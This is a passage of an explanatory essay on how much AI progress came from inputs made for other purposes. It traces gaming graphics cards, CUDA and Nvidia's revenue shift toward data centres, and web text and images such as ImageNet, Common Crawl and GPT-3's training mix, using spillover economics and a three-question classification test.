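# How much AI progress came from outside AI: gaming chips, web text, cloud computing and open-source software

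## Deciding what counts as a spillover

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) was built partly with things people made for other purposes. AI developers trained early systems on graphics chips from video-game computers, using text and photographs that people had put online for one another. They rented machines in data centres that companies had built for shopping and web search, and they wrote their programs on top of free software. Economists call a benefit a spillover when it reaches people who did not pay for or direct the work that produced it. There is no accepted figure for how much of AI's progress came from spillovers, and any estimate must first define what counts as one.

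### A network trained on a gaming card

In 2010 four researchers in Lugano, Switzerland, trained a neural network, a program made of many adjustable numbers called weights, to read handwritten digits. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test images in MNIST, the standard benchmark for the task (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, 2010). Nobody had published a lower error rate. Their learning algorithm was decades old, but they added size (12 million weights), a stream of slightly distorted copies of the training images, and a GeForce GTX 280, a graphics card for PC games. The card had gone on sale in June 2008 for $649 at Amazon, Newegg and other online shops (BetaNews, *NVIDIA launches new GPUs, ATI lies in wait*, 2008).

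Training that network took 114.5 hours, just under five days. The card did the core arithmetic about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, so without it the same run might have taken 4,580 hours, a little over six months, though probably less because some steps gained less than fortyfold. The speedup depended heavily on the job. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, had tried the same model of card at Stanford a year earlier. Their largest network ran more than 70 times as fast as on a dual-core processor and their smallest about 13 times as fast, while a different learning method ran only 5 to 15 times as fast.

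Cases like this raise two questions that people often confuse. The first is what share of the growth in AI's abilities over some period came from inputs such as the gaming card. The second is how long the same result would have been delayed if the card had never existed.

A large share does not imply a long delay, because somebody might soon have produced a substitute. Cireşan and colleagues put the growth in computing power per euro at 100 to 1,000 times per decade. At that pace, researchers would have waited between five and eight years for ordinary processors to deliver 40 times as much per euro (10 × log 40 / log 1,000 is 5.3, and 10 × log 40 / log 100 is 8.0). They could also have linked many machines into a cluster, which *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, a Stanford paper on training networks with off-the-shelf hardware, describes as the other main way to get more computing power,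 with engineering difficulties of its own. An estimate of the delay has to include a guess about how soon researchers would have made clusters work.

### Compute, price-performance and effective compute

Training a network means running it on many examples and adjusting its weights slightly each time to reduce its errors. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a system or to run it once trained. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, treat ordinary processors, graphics chips and rented cloud machines as different ways of delivering one product, computation, and that view is useful here.

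A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Games need such a chip because a screen has a million or more points, and computing the colour of each takes much the same arithmetic. A neural network also repeats the same small multiplications and additions across a large table of weights. The GTX 280 GPU had 240 small processors for this work, when a desktop computer's main processor had two or four cores.

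Price-performance is how much calculation a dollar of hardware buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures it in calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar of purchase price, excluding electricity and cooling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares two Nvidia data-centre chips. The recent GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Across all AI chips bought, Epoch AI estimates that price-performance improved by an average of about 49% a year.

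Besides better hardware, AI has gained from algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that let a model reach the same ability with less compute. A new method that matches last year's best score with a third of the compute is a threefold gain. Falling prices do not measure this gain directly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped five- to tenfold a year for leading models, and attributes the drop to economic forces and better hardware as well as better algorithms.

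Effective compute combines all this in one number. It is compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress, and since compute depends on how much hardware people buy and what each dollar gets them, its growth (for training runs of the same length) breaks down as:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × algorithmic progress

In an invented example, spending doubles, price-performance doubles, and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 times. Growth accounting splits a growth rate into the parts that each input contributed. It uses logarithms because the logarithms of factors that multiply can be added. Price-performance accounts for log 2 / log 12, or 28%, of the growth, spending for another 28%, and algorithmic progress for 44%. If the whole gain in price-performance came from outside AI, and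 nothing else did, the outside share for that period would be 28%. This calculation doesn't measure the counterfactual delay, meaning how many years later a result would have come if one input had been missing.

### Cheap products and borrowed ideas

Economists use "spillover" to mean two different things, which Griliches (1998) separates in *The Search for R&D Spillovers*. In the first, one industry buys a research-heavy product from another for less than its full quality is worth. In the second, researchers in one industry borrow ideas from researchers in another, which can happen even if the two industries never trade. Los and Verspagen call these rent spillovers and knowledge spillovers, and complain that people often confuse them. Griliches's example of a rent spillover is the computer industry. Competition kept computer makers from charging for most of their improvements, so the gains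 went to the industries that bought computers, especially the biggest buyers.

A gaming card in a research laboratory is mostly a rent spillover. The laboratory paid a gamer's price for a card that, on the right job, could do the work of dozens of processors. The price was low because so many gamers shared the cost of the design. Nvidia, the card's maker, spent $908.9 million on research and development in the year to January 2010, according to its results on GlobeNewswire (2010). It had sold more than a billion GeForce chips in 12 years, according to its *2011 Annual Review* (2011). That is about 83 million chips a year, which puts the research cost at roughly $11 a chip. If the only customers had been 10,000 AI researchers, each buying one card a year, the same budget would have come to about $91,000 a card. Both figures are crude, because the budget also covered mobile chips and sales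 varied from year to year, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

AI researchers also borrowed some knowledge from outside the field, such as ways of splitting a calculation into thousands of pieces that run side by side, but they still had to do much of the work themselves. Raina and colleagues found that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers on their graphics card took about 20 milliseconds, of which only 0.5% was spent on the calculation and the rest on moving data in and out. They reorganised the learning procedure so that the weights stayed on the card throughout. Work like theirs is an AI-specific input, something that people make or buy mainly for AI.

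Griliches did not regard rent spillovers as real knowledge spillovers. He called them "just consequences of conventional measurement problems" because, if price indexes measured quality properly, the improvement would show up in the industry that made it, and the buyer would simply be responding to a cheaper input. The distinction matters a great deal for measuring productivity by industry, but much less for tracing where AI's progress came from, because either way somebody outside AI paid for the improvement.

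In the 1990s, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the related idea of a general-purpose technology, one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that makes further invention easier in those industries. Steam power and semiconductors are examples, and Coyle and Hampton count cheap computation as another. The idea adds a feedback loop to Griliches's picture. Each new use enlarges the market, sales in the larger market pay for a better product, and the better product attracts more uses. An industry that starts as a minor beneficiary of other people's spending can become the main customer.

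### A test with three questions

An outside input is something AI uses that, at the date in question, people made and paid for mainly for other purposes. The date is essential, for the reason just given. To classify an input, pick a date and ask:

1. Whom did its makers make it for?
2. Who paid for it, and what did they want from it?
3. Would it have come at about the same time without demand from AI?

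"About the same time" can reasonably be taken to mean within a year or so. The timing question is the hardest to answer because it is counterfactual. Where the answers conflict, or the money came from both inside and outside AI, splitting the input by share of spending is better than forcing it into one category.

| Input and date | Made for | Paid for by | Same timing without AI? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
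| GTX 280 gaming card, 2009 | PC gamers | Mostly consumers | Yes | Outside |
| Vera Rubin data-centre system, 2026 | AI developers and cloud companies | The same companies | No | AI-specific |
| Wikipedia, 2009 | Human readers | Donors, and volunteers with their time | Yes | Outside |
| PyTorch, 2017 | Machine-learning programmers | Facebook | No | AI-specific |

The gaming card is the easiest of the four to classify, though it was never only for games. Nvidia's *Fiscal Year 2010 Form 10-K* (2010) describes the GeForce line as chips for playing games, editing photos and watching video, and lists a separate line, Tesla, for scientific computing. Nvidia's launch announcement, which appears in TweakTown's *NVIDIA GTX 200 Series Launched* (2008), also promoted the card as a general-purpose processor, giving the example of converting a video for an iPod. These other uses don't change the card's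 classification, because video conversion and the drug-molecule simulations and oil surveys Nvidia was promoting its chips for all lie outside AI, just as games do.

By 2026 the answers for Nvidia's main products had reversed. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion, or 93%, came from data-centre products. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) attributes the growth to demand for AI infrastructure. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) splits the data-centre revenue into $60.1 billion from "hyperscale" customers, the companies that run the largest data centres, and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses. Several of the hyperscale companies earn most of their money from advertising or shopping, but their chips still don't count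 as an outside input, because the test concerns what the buyer wanted, wherever the money came from.

Even a chip designed for AI depends partly on work done outside AI. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman attributes the rise in performance to better semiconductor manufacturing and to designs specialised for AI. Buyers of phones and personal computers paid for much of that manufacturing progress over the decades. A careful analyst therefore applies the test to each layer of a product as well as to the whole.

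Wikipedia meets every test for an outside input. Volunteers began writing it for human readers in 2001, and donors paid for the servers. It is hard to classify as either a rent spillover or a knowledge spillover, since nobody sells it and copying it takes nothing away from other readers, but that doesn't affect whether it counts as an outside input.

A spillover can come from within AI itself. PyTorch, for example, is a free software library for building and training neural networks, which Facebook's AI researchers released to the public in 2017. A student who downloads it gets a spillover, because they benefit from work they did not pay for. But its makers wrote it for AI and would have had no reason to write it otherwise, so the benefit passes from one part of the AI field to another. Python, the general-purpose programming language through which most people use PyTorch, is by contrast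 an outside input.

Of these examples, Nvidia's chips show most clearly how an input can change class. The two rows in the table are seventeen years apart, and a single quarter's revenue in 2026 was about 35 times the company's revenue for all of fiscal 2010. For part of the time between, gamers and AI developers both paid for progress, so no single date marks the switch. Treating every GPU as a by-product of gaming will overstate the outside share for recent years, and treating every GPU as AI hardware will understate it for 2010. The standard lists of chips don't resolve how to classify them. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* includes a GPU if developers used it to train a notable model, which is a sensible rule for tracking performance but can include gaming cards.

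### What "ungoverned" can mean

Companies, online communities and governments all had some control over these inputs. Nvidia decided which chips to make and what to charge. Wikipedia has rules, editors and a licence. Copyright law covered most of the text and pictures on the web, and export rules covered some powerful computers. Public money also supported some of the research. DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the US Office of Naval Research supported the Stanford work on the GTX 280, and a Swiss government innovation commission supported the Lugano work.

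The narrower claim that nobody used these inputs to control how fast AI advanced holds up. DARPA's grant comes closest to an exception, because it funded machine-learning research and so was meant to advance AI. But the grant paid for researchers' work with the card. It gave DARPA no control over the card's design, its price or who else could buy it, and it was not a decision about how fast the whole field should advance.

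A technology can be "ungoverned" in this sense even if nobody was negligent and control would have been impractical. A government that wanted to slow AI in 2009 by restricting the GTX 280 would have had to police a gaming card that anyone could order online, just to affect a few laboratories. Compute governance, the use of control over chips or monitoring of large-scale computing to steer AI, is easier to imagine when the chips are AI-specific and the buyers are few. One of its tools is the compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. Cireşan and colleagues counted more than 10^15 weight updates for a trained network. At about six operations per update, their record-setting run used roughly 10^16 operations, about a billionth of the EU threshold.

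## Tracing gaming graphics chips

Gaming cards became useful to AI because drawing a scene and training a neural network both consist largely of multiplying tables of numbers. Researchers were using the cards for neural networks years before the Lugano team set its handwriting record, but the early cards accepted only instructions for drawing pictures. Making them easy to program took public research money and then, according to Nvidia's chief executive, nearly all the profit the company was earning from game players. Nvidia's yearly revenue from data centres first exceeded its revenue from gaming in 2022.

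### One calculation with two uses

Mathematicians call a table of numbers a matrix. Here is a small one:

```
2  1
0  3
```

Applying it to a pair of numbers such as (4, 5) means multiplying each row by the pair, number by number, and adding up the results within each row. The top row gives 2 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 13 and the bottom row gives 0 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 15, so the answer is (13, 15).

In a game, 4 and 5 could be the position of one corner of a triangle, and the matrix could be a change of viewpoint that moves the corner to (13, 15). Games build their scenes out of triangles and move every corner again for each frame. (Real games use four-by-four matrices because they work in three dimensions and need a fourth number to handle shifts and perspective.) In a neural network, 4 and 5 could be the brightness of two points in a photograph, and each row of the matrix would hold the weights of one artificial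 neuron. The neurons would produce 13 and 15, and a simple step such as replacing negative numbers with zero would usually follow.

Applying the same matrix to the pairs (4, 5), (1, 0) and (0, 2) gives (13, 15), (2, 0) and (2, 6). None of these six numbers depends on the others, so six small processors could compute them at the same time. The work grows quickly with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the standard way takes a billion multiplications, spread over a million independent answers.

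Training adds two more steps of the same kind. Suppose that for the input (4, 5) the first output was too high by 1 and the second too low by 1, so the errors are (1, −1). To work out how the previous layer contributed, the program flips the matrix along its diagonal and multiplies it by the errors, which gives (2, −2). To correct the weights, it multiplies every error by every input:

```
 4   5
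−4  −5
```

It then subtracts a small fraction of this table from the weights. With a fraction of 0.01, the weights become 1.96 and 0.95 in the top row and 0.04 and 3.05 in the bottom row. The same input now gives 12.59 and 15.41, so both outputs have moved in the right direction.

*Why GEMM is at the heart of deep learning* (Warden, 2015) reproduces a breakdown of the running time of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Layers that programmers implement as matrix multiplication took 95% of the time on a GPU and 89% on an ordinary processor. The standard routine for matrix multiplication belongs to a software library that dates from 1979, long before anyone used it for networks of this kind, so the routine also came from outside AI.

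### Networks drawn as pictures

In the early 2000s, anyone who wanted a graphics card to do a calculation had to describe it as a picture. *GPU implementation of neural networks* (Oh and Jung, 2004), from Soongsil University in Seoul, did this for a network that detected text in images. Oh and Jung stored the network's weights and inputs as two textures, the kind of image that a game wraps around an object. They then had the card draw one rectangle covering the whole screen. To colour the point in row *i* and column *j*, the card multiplied row *i* of the weights by column *j* of the inputs, entry by entry, and added up the results. The finished picture was the product of the two matrices. They took the method from a chapter in a 2003 book on shaders, the small programs that set the position and colour of things in a game scene.

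The job ran about 22 times as fast on a Radeon 9700 Pro, a gaming card from Nvidia's rival ATI, as on an ordinary processor. The card spent almost 90% of its time preparing the textures and less than 6% doing the multiplication. The test covered only running a finished network, which takes much less work than training one. The university's own research fund paid for the test.

A year later, a group mostly from Microsoft Research used gaming cards for training as well. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard broke the learning procedure into about twenty shaders and trained a two-layer network on the MNIST digits. With 1,000 units in the middle layer, an Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra trained the network 3.3 times as fast as their own program on a 3-gigahertz Pentium 4. But Intel's tuned mathematics library made training on the same Pentium 2.2 times as fast,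 so the card was only about 1.5 times as fast as well-written software. With 200 units, the Pentium running Intel's library was faster than the card.

An ATI card in the same test trained 7.0 times as fast, but the resulting network made about twice as many errors. The ATI card stored each number in 24 bits, while the Nvidia card used 32. Training makes many tiny changes to the weights, and these are lost if the weights are stored with too few digits. At the ATI card's precision, adding 0.000001 to 1 still gives 1, whereas 32 bits are enough to record the change. In a game, the lower precision would only slightly change the colour of a point, which a player would rarely notice.

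Steinkraus and colleagues had tried gaming cards because of bad experiences with hardware built for machine learning, which was expensive, unreliable, poorly documented and obsolete within a few years. A high-end gaming card cost between $200 and $500, and each new generation ran old programs faster. The most recent upgrade had doubled the speed of their code.

They also found that the cards suited some methods much better than others. They ruled out decision trees, support vector machines and several other popular techniques because these need to fetch data from memory too often. Neural networks fitted well as long as the weights stayed on the card.

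In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006), Chellapilla, Puri and Simard extended the approach to convolutional networks, which later became the standard design for recognising images. A convolutional network slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across an image to detect the same pattern in every position. They turned this into matrix multiplication by copying each patch of the image into its own column and multiplying the filters by all the columns at once. On an ordinary processor, this rearrangement and a good mathematics library made the network 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast, and their graphics-card version was 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast.

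Most of that gain was available without a graphics card, so a researcher in 2006 could reasonably have decided that rewriting everything as shaders was not worth the trouble. The case for gaming cards became much stronger over the next three years, as the chips got faster and easier to program.

### From Brook to CUDA

Efforts to make graphics chips easier to program began at Stanford, with publicly funded research that was not about AI. In *Brook for GPUs*, Buck, Foley and colleagues (2004) extended the widely used programming language C with commands for applying one operation to a long stream of data. Their compiler, which translated code into instructions for the hardware, handled many details of the graphics system, so programmers could use the card for calculations without thinking in terms of triangles and textures.

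Ian Buck, the first author, was also one of the three people who trained the digit network on a GeForce card in 2005. By then he had moved to Nvidia, where he helped create CUDA, the company's system for running general programs on its graphics chips. According to slides from a talk by Baratault (2008), Nvidia started investing in general computing on GPUs in 2004 and had hired specialists in compilers and scientific computing. This was a knowledge spillover from a university to a company, some years before the company's chips mattered much to AI.

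The first chip with built-in support for CUDA went on sale in November 2006 in the GeForce 8800 cards, at $599 and $449. *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (Associated Press, 2006) describes hardcore gamers as the initial target market and mentions that the chip could also handle calculations other than graphics. The computer-graphics magazine CGW (2007) reported that developers could download a test version of the programming tools by February 2007. The tools let them write programs for the card in ordinary C.

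Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave his reasons for the decision in a 2026 interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. He said programmers choose a system that many people already own. Nvidia was selling millions of GeForce chips a year, so it would put CUDA on all of them, "whether customers use it or not", and send people to universities to teach it. He also credits the earlier move to standard 32-bit arithmetic with attracting researchers who had been writing for other kinds of processor. The experiment with the ATI card supports that last claim.

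Huang said that CUDA raised the company's costs by 50% when its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product, was 35%. On those figures, the cost of making a chip that sold for $100 rose from $65 to $97.50. The gross profit fell from $35 to $2.50, which fits his statement that CUDA consumed all of it. He added that gamers would not pay more for a feature they didn't use, and that the company's market value fell to about $1.5 billion.

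These are one man's recollections, almost twenty years later, of a decision that made his company's fortune. He was unsure of the company's market value before the fall and gave figures from $6 billion to $8 billion. CUDA may also explain only part of the drop, because share prices fell everywhere in the 2008 financial crisis. The claim that CUDA was a heavy cost for several years is more credible than the exact numbers.

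Game players supplied the revenue that funded CUDA, but if Huang is right that they paid no extra, the cost came out of profits that would otherwise have gone to Nvidia's shareholders. As of 2007, CUDA passes the three-question test for an outside input. Nvidia made it for scientists, engineers and other programmers, paid for it with money from games, and developed it before AI was a market worth serving. Huang said many scientists came across CUDA on cards they had bought to play games or on clusters their laboratories had assembled from PC parts.

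### Measuring the gain

Raina and colleagues used CUDA for the Stanford experiments of 2009, and their timings show why the gain varied so much. They measured how long each machine took to train networks on a million small pieces of photographs. The smallest network, which gained about thirteenfold, had 576 inputs and 1,024 hidden units. The largest had 4,096 inputs, 11,008 hidden units and 45 million weights. Training it took almost 35 hours on a dual-core processor and 29 minutes on the GTX 280. Large matrices give a card enough independent work to keep its small processors busy while some wait for data. A network built from many small matrices ran only about ten times as fast on the card as on the processor.

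Raina and colleagues wanted to use tens of millions of examples. At the measured rates, training the largest network on 30 million examples would have taken about six weeks on the processor and just over 14 hours on the card. Researchers facing a six-week run would usually have chosen a smaller network. The comparable networks that Raina and colleagues list from 2006 to 2008 had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, and with the card they could train one with about 100 million.

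The comparison was reasonably fair for a desktop computer, because the processor ran on both cores and used the faster of two highly optimised mathematics libraries. A server with more cores would have narrowed the gap, and engineers later disputed claims of speed-ups this large in general.

Andrew Ng, one of the three Stanford researchers, then took part in the best-known attempt to train a very large network without graphics cards. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes a network with a billion weights, trained for three days on 1,000 machines with 16 processor cores each. The network learned from 10 million still images, each from a different YouTube video, with no labels to indicate what they showed. Even so, one of its artificial neurons came to respond to human faces and could separate them from other pictures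 with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "not a face". A single copy of the network filled 169 machines. The team ran five copies side by side, each learning from a different part of the data, and central servers collected their changes to the weights.

In 2013 Ng, four Stanford colleagues and Bryan Catanzaro of Nvidia trained networks of that size on a few gaming cards. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* describes a cluster of 16 servers, each with four GeForce GTX 680 cards. Three of the servers, with at most 12 cards in total, could train a billion-weight network in a couple of days, although retellings of the experiment often give a different number of cards. The full cluster of 64 cards could train a network with 11.2 billion weights in about three days.

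The two projects ran different calculations, so they don't show that 12 gaming cards equalled 16,000 processor cores. Le and colleagues trained all the layers of their network together, while the 2013 team trained one layer at a time. The networks also differed in size and detail. When the 2013 team repeated the face test, its network with 1.8 billion weights scored 88.2%, against 64.7% for guessing. Its network with 11.2 billion weights scored 86.5%, so the extra computing power did not improve the result on this task.

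Besides gaming cards, the 2013 system needed fast networking. A card could process an image in milliseconds, but copying a gigabyte of weights between machines over an ordinary office network would have taken at least eight seconds. The team connected the servers with InfiniBand, which at its top speed could move a gigabyte in about a seventh of a second. InfiniBand and the message-passing software that ran over it were already standard in scientific supercomputers, so they also came from outside AI. AI researchers contributed a good deal of their own work too. Their first version of the main calculation used less than a third of the card's capacity. They raised that to most of its capacity by restructuring the neural network so that neighbouring neurons shared the same inputs, which let the card use larger matrices.

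Google's run showed that a rich company could train a billion-weight network without gaming chips. With the cards, a university department could train one too. Huang went much further in a video, claiming that "without CUDA, there would be no AI" (quoted by the German technology news site heise in *Jensen Huang*, 2026). Google's 16,000-core network is evidence against the literal claim, but it doesn't show how much longer progress would have taken without CUDA.

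### AlexNet

The result that persuaded many researchers to switch to neural networks came from a network trained on two gaming cards in Toronto. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes the network, now called AlexNet, which they entered in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Contestants trained programs on 1.2 million labelled photographs to sort new ones into 1,000 categories. The main measure was the top-five error rate, the share of photographs whose correct category was not among a program's five best guesses.

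AlexNet had 60 million weights and took five to six days to train on two GeForce GTX 580 cards. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half the neurons on each and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. On its own, the network had an error rate of 18.2%, compared with 26.2% for the contest's runner-up, which did not use a neural network of this kind.

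The winning entry's usually quoted error rate of 15.3% came from averaging the answers of seven networks. Five were like the one just described and would have taken 25 to 30 days to train one after another on a single pair of cards. The other two had an extra layer and were first trained on a much larger collection of 15 million images. One network trained for a few days on two gaming cards was enough to beat the other entries by 8 percentage points, and cutting the error by another 3 points took several times as much computing.

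The team's own methods contributed to the result along with the hardware. They used a simpler rule for a neuron's output, replacing negative numbers with zero, and a smaller test network using it reached a given error rate six times as fast as one using the traditional rule. During training they randomly switched off half the neurons in some layers. This technique, called dropout, stopped the network from memorising its examples but roughly doubled the number of training steps needed. They also made extra training images by shifting and mirroring the originals, using the ordinary processor while the cards trained on the previous batch. Without a fast card, these methods would have been much harder to test on a network this large.

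Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by the memory on the cards and by how long they were willing to spend training it. They expected their results to improve as faster GPUs and bigger datasets became available. Waiting was a sensible plan for an AI laboratory in 2012, because game players were still paying for most of the faster GPUs.

### When AI became the larger customer

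Nvidia's annual results show how long this lasted. Its financial year ends in late January, so fiscal 2023 covers most of 2022.

| Fiscal year | Gaming revenue ($bn) | Data-centre revenue ($bn) | Gaming as share of all revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 44% |
| 2017 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 59% |
| 2019 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 53% |
| 2021 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 47% |
| 2022 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 46% |
| 2023 | 9.1 | 15.0 | 34% |
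| 2024 | 10.4 | 47.5 | 17% |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 115.2 | 9% |

Nvidia's data-centre revenue first exceeded its gaming revenue in a single quarter in mid-2020, soon after the company bought Mellanox, a maker of data-centre networking equipment. Gaming then moved ahead again. Fiscal 2023 was the first full year in which data centres brought in more than gaming, partly because gaming sales fell by more than a quarter that year. Over the whole decade, gaming revenue grew more than fivefold and data-centre revenue grew more than 360-fold.

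Neither column perfectly separates gaming demand from AI demand. In the earlier years, the data-centre figure included a good deal of scientific computing unrelated to AI. The gaming figure included cards that AI researchers bought for their laboratories and that others bought to mine cryptocurrency. Revenue also isn't the same as research spending, which is what improves the next chip. Chip designs and software can serve both markets, and no published figure divides their cost between them.

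These problems don't change the broad pattern. Until about 2020, games were the larger market, and AI developers benefited from improvements that others mostly paid for. From 2020 to 2022, gamers and AI developers paid similar amounts. From fiscal 2024, the money from games was too small to matter much to AI. The share of a GPU's development cost attributed to sources outside AI should therefore fall gradually over these years.

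In the quarter to October 2026, data centres brought in 93% of Nvidia's revenue, and everything else, including games, brought in $8.2 billion. Nvidia reported that its operating expenses, which include research but not the cost of making its products, were $9.2 billion in the same quarter. Sales outside data centres could not have covered those expenses even if the products had cost nothing to make. Sales to AI customers were more than ten times the expenses.

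Nvidia no longer reports its gaming revenue separately. In the quarter to January 2026, the last with a separate gaming figure, GeForce cards brought in $3.7 billion, against more than $62 billion from AI and server hardware, according to heise. From the next quarter, Nvidia merged gaming with workstations, cars and other devices in a category called "Edge Computing", according to Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026). The new category matches the sum of the old ones, so analysts can still compare data centres with everything else over time, but they have to guess how much gaming alone contributed after January 2026.

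### AI's effect on gaming cards

Games now benefit from AI in turn. According to heise, Nvidia's RTX 5000 gaming cards were only moderately faster than the previous generation, apart from the most expensive model, and Nvidia set them apart mainly through AI features. One of these makes motion look smoother by generating extra images between the frames that the card draws in the usual way. Players who value this benefit from AI research that other customers largely paid for, but some players have criticised how Nvidia's newest AI software makes characters' faces look.

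AI has also made gaming cards harder to supply. Every graphics card needs memory chips, and AI data centres need them in enormous quantities. A few companies make most of the world's memory chips, and they can shift some of their production towards customers who pay more. In 2026, demand from AI made memory for gaming cards scarcer.

Nvidia acknowledged early in the year that memory supply was tight. Specific figures for cuts in gaming card production came from supply-chain reports and remain rumours unless the company confirms them. Nvidia's accounts are little help in checking them, because gaming is now reported in a combined category where growth in car or workstation chips can hide a fall in card sales. The earlier, separate gaming figure would have shown such a fall, although weak demand could also have caused it.

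## Tracing web text and images

Gaming cards made it possible to train larger networks, but larger networks need more examples. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, and later language models learned from hundreds of billions of words. People had made nearly all of this material for other people to look at or read. Since about 2023, website owners have blocked many of the programs that collect text and images, publishers have sold licences or sued, and AI developers have paid for more data made to order.

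### Why nobody could commission the text

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage. Each sentence teaches it very little, so it needs many sentences on every subject it is meant to handle.

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Some passages were repeated several times, and the published figures imply about 238 billion tokens of distinct text, or roughly 180 billion words at the usual rate of three-quarters of a word per token.

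Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, assume that people write 30 words a minute, which leaves no time to think. If OpenAI had hired people to write all this text at that speed, the 180 billion words would have taken 100 million hours, or about 50,000 people typing full time for a year. Reusing text would have reduced that number. Kandpal and Raffel cite an experiment in which a model lost little quality when it trained on the same data four times. With that much repetition, OpenAI would still have needed about 16,000 typists, and they would have had to know about a wide range of subjects.

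### Photographs and their labels

AI researchers got pictures free but paid to have them labelled. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers built ImageNet, the image collection behind the contest that AlexNet won. They took a list of nouns from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and searched for each noun in several languages on the photo-sharing site Flickr and other search engines. They then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check whether each picture matched its noun. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part. By August 2014 ImageNet held 14,197,122 labelled images.

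PASCAL VOC, an older contest, used 19,737 images in 2010, few enough for a small group to label by hand. The ImageNet contest used 1,461,406 that year. Deng (2009) had argued that "traditional data collection methods" could not produce a database on this scale.

The photographs count as an outside input under the three-question test, because people took them for their own reasons and would have put them online anyway. The labels are AI-specific, because ImageNet's makers ordered and paid for them. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, calls this labelling "ghost work", a term coined by anthropologist Mary Gray and computer scientist Siddharth Suri for paid human labour that users of the finished technology rarely notice.

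A language model doesn't need labels of this kind, because it is trained to predict the next word, which is already in the text. Developers could therefore train on ordinary web pages in bulk, as long as somebody had collected them.

### An archive built to compete with Google

The collector was usually Common Crawl, a small Californian non-profit that has been copying web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) traces it to Gil Elbaz, who founded it in 2007 and paid for it. Elbaz had sold an advertising company to Google and worked at Google for four years. He left because he feared that its huge store of data would make it a "monopoly of innovation", and he wanted small companies and individuals to have similar data.

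For most of Common Crawl's history, its users were mainly researchers from various fields. Language model developers became the largest group only in recent years. The archive was therefore an outside input when it collected the pages later used to train GPT-3, between 2016 and 2019. It may since have begun to lose that status, as Nvidia's chips did. The pages themselves are a separate input, and people still write most of them for human readers.

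The archive contains a lot of menus, error messages, duplicates and abuse, so developers needed a way to find the better pages. One way was to use Reddit, a discussion site whose users post links and vote on them. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) recounts that OpenAI trained GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, on pages that Reddit users had linked to. *The Pile* (2021), which describes a free collection of training text, explains that votes for a link were a rough measure of the page's quality. Reddit's users did this sorting for AI developers unpaid, somewhat as Mechanical Turk workers had done paid sorting for ImageNet. Baack objects that the votes are a poor guide to quality because Reddit's users are a fairly uniform group that includes some toxic communities.

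### GPT-3's data mix

OpenAI listed the datasets used to train GPT-3, which developers of leading models now rarely do. In the table below, the shares of all tokens are calculated from the token counts, and the other columns come from OpenAI.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of all tokens | Sampling weight | Times read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
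| WebText2 (pages linked on Reddit) | 19 | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3 | 1% | 3% | 3.4 |

The sampling weight is the fraction of training examples drawn from a source. Common Crawl's weight was 60%, so 180 billion of the model's 300 billion training tokens came from it. That was less than half of the 410 billion tokens in the filtered archive. Wikipedia supplied about 9 billion tokens from a stock of only 3 billion, so the model trained on the whole encyclopedia about three times. A Wikipedia passage was nearly eight times as likely to be sampled as a Common Crawl passage of the same length, because OpenAI judged Wikipedia's text to be better.

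The figures contain small inconsistencies. The weights add up to 101% because of rounding. WebText2's weight of 22% implies that the model read it 3.5 times, but the published figure is 2.9, and rounding can't explain the difference.

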